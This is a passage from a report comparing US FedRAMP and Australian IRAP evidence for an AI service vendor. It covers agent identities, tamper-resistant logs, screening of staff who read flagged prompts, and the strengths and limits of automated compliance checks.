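| Programs and agents | Evidence of secure keys and automatic rotation | A separate identity and register entry for each agent (ISM-2133, ISM-2134) |
| Logs | Proof that the central log resists tampering | Proof that the vendor cannot alter records of its own access (ISM-2125) |
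| Readers of flagged prompts | Staff screening records | Their employer, location and access to text from the Australian region |

The vendor's evidence does not cover the department's own users and agents, so the department has to assess those itself.

Even a recent file of American test results is only a copy to an IRAP assessor, so the vendor should give the assessor access to its live checking system and let them repeat some of the tests.

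The vendor could reduce the duplication by adopting Australia's deadlines everywhere, since FedRAMP now lets providers choose most of their own values. One automated check for accounts still open after an employee's last day would then serve both assessments.

The American package also includes a secure configuration guide, which explains the settings customers must choose. FedRAMP's preview of its 2026 rules required US agencies to review these guides and apply the relevant settings (FedRAMP, 2026). An Australian department should ask for the guide and check that each setting exists in its own region.

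### Automated evidence and its limits

The case for automated evidence is strongest when something breaks between assessments. Suppose an engineer accidentally switches on text-message codes for administrators. If the mistake is equally likely at any time, and the next check always catches it, the average delay before anyone notices is half the interval between checks:

- hourly check: 30 minutes
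- quarterly report: about 45 days
- yearly assessment: about six months
- assessment every 24 months: about a year.

Software can also record how often each measure failed. A provider cannot prepare for an hourly check as it can for an annual visit. In its account of its pilot, FedRAMP welcomes the end of the rush to complete paperwork before an audit.

One objection to automated checks is that they cover only what they were written to cover. If the provider's script reads a list of administrators that omits contractors, it will report success every hour even if the contractors sign in with weak passwords. The provider both writes the script and pays the assessor who reviews it, an arrangement that *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes as a conflict of interest. Assessors in the 20x pilot said they were unsure how deeply to test.

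FedRAMP's rules address part of this objection. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the working service, speak to its engineers and test their explanations. It has also kept periodic reporting. Providers must submit quarterly reports, give notice of significant changes and report some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

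Automated evidence is clearly better for sign-in settings, account removal and expired credentials, provided that an assessor has examined the checks. It is much weaker for judging whether an agent still needs its access or whether a contract lets too many people read prompts, because a script cannot decide what a department should allow. An Australian agency could therefore ask its provider for monthly results from the automated checks, and have its own staff or an assessor use the time saved to review the provider's access to prompts.
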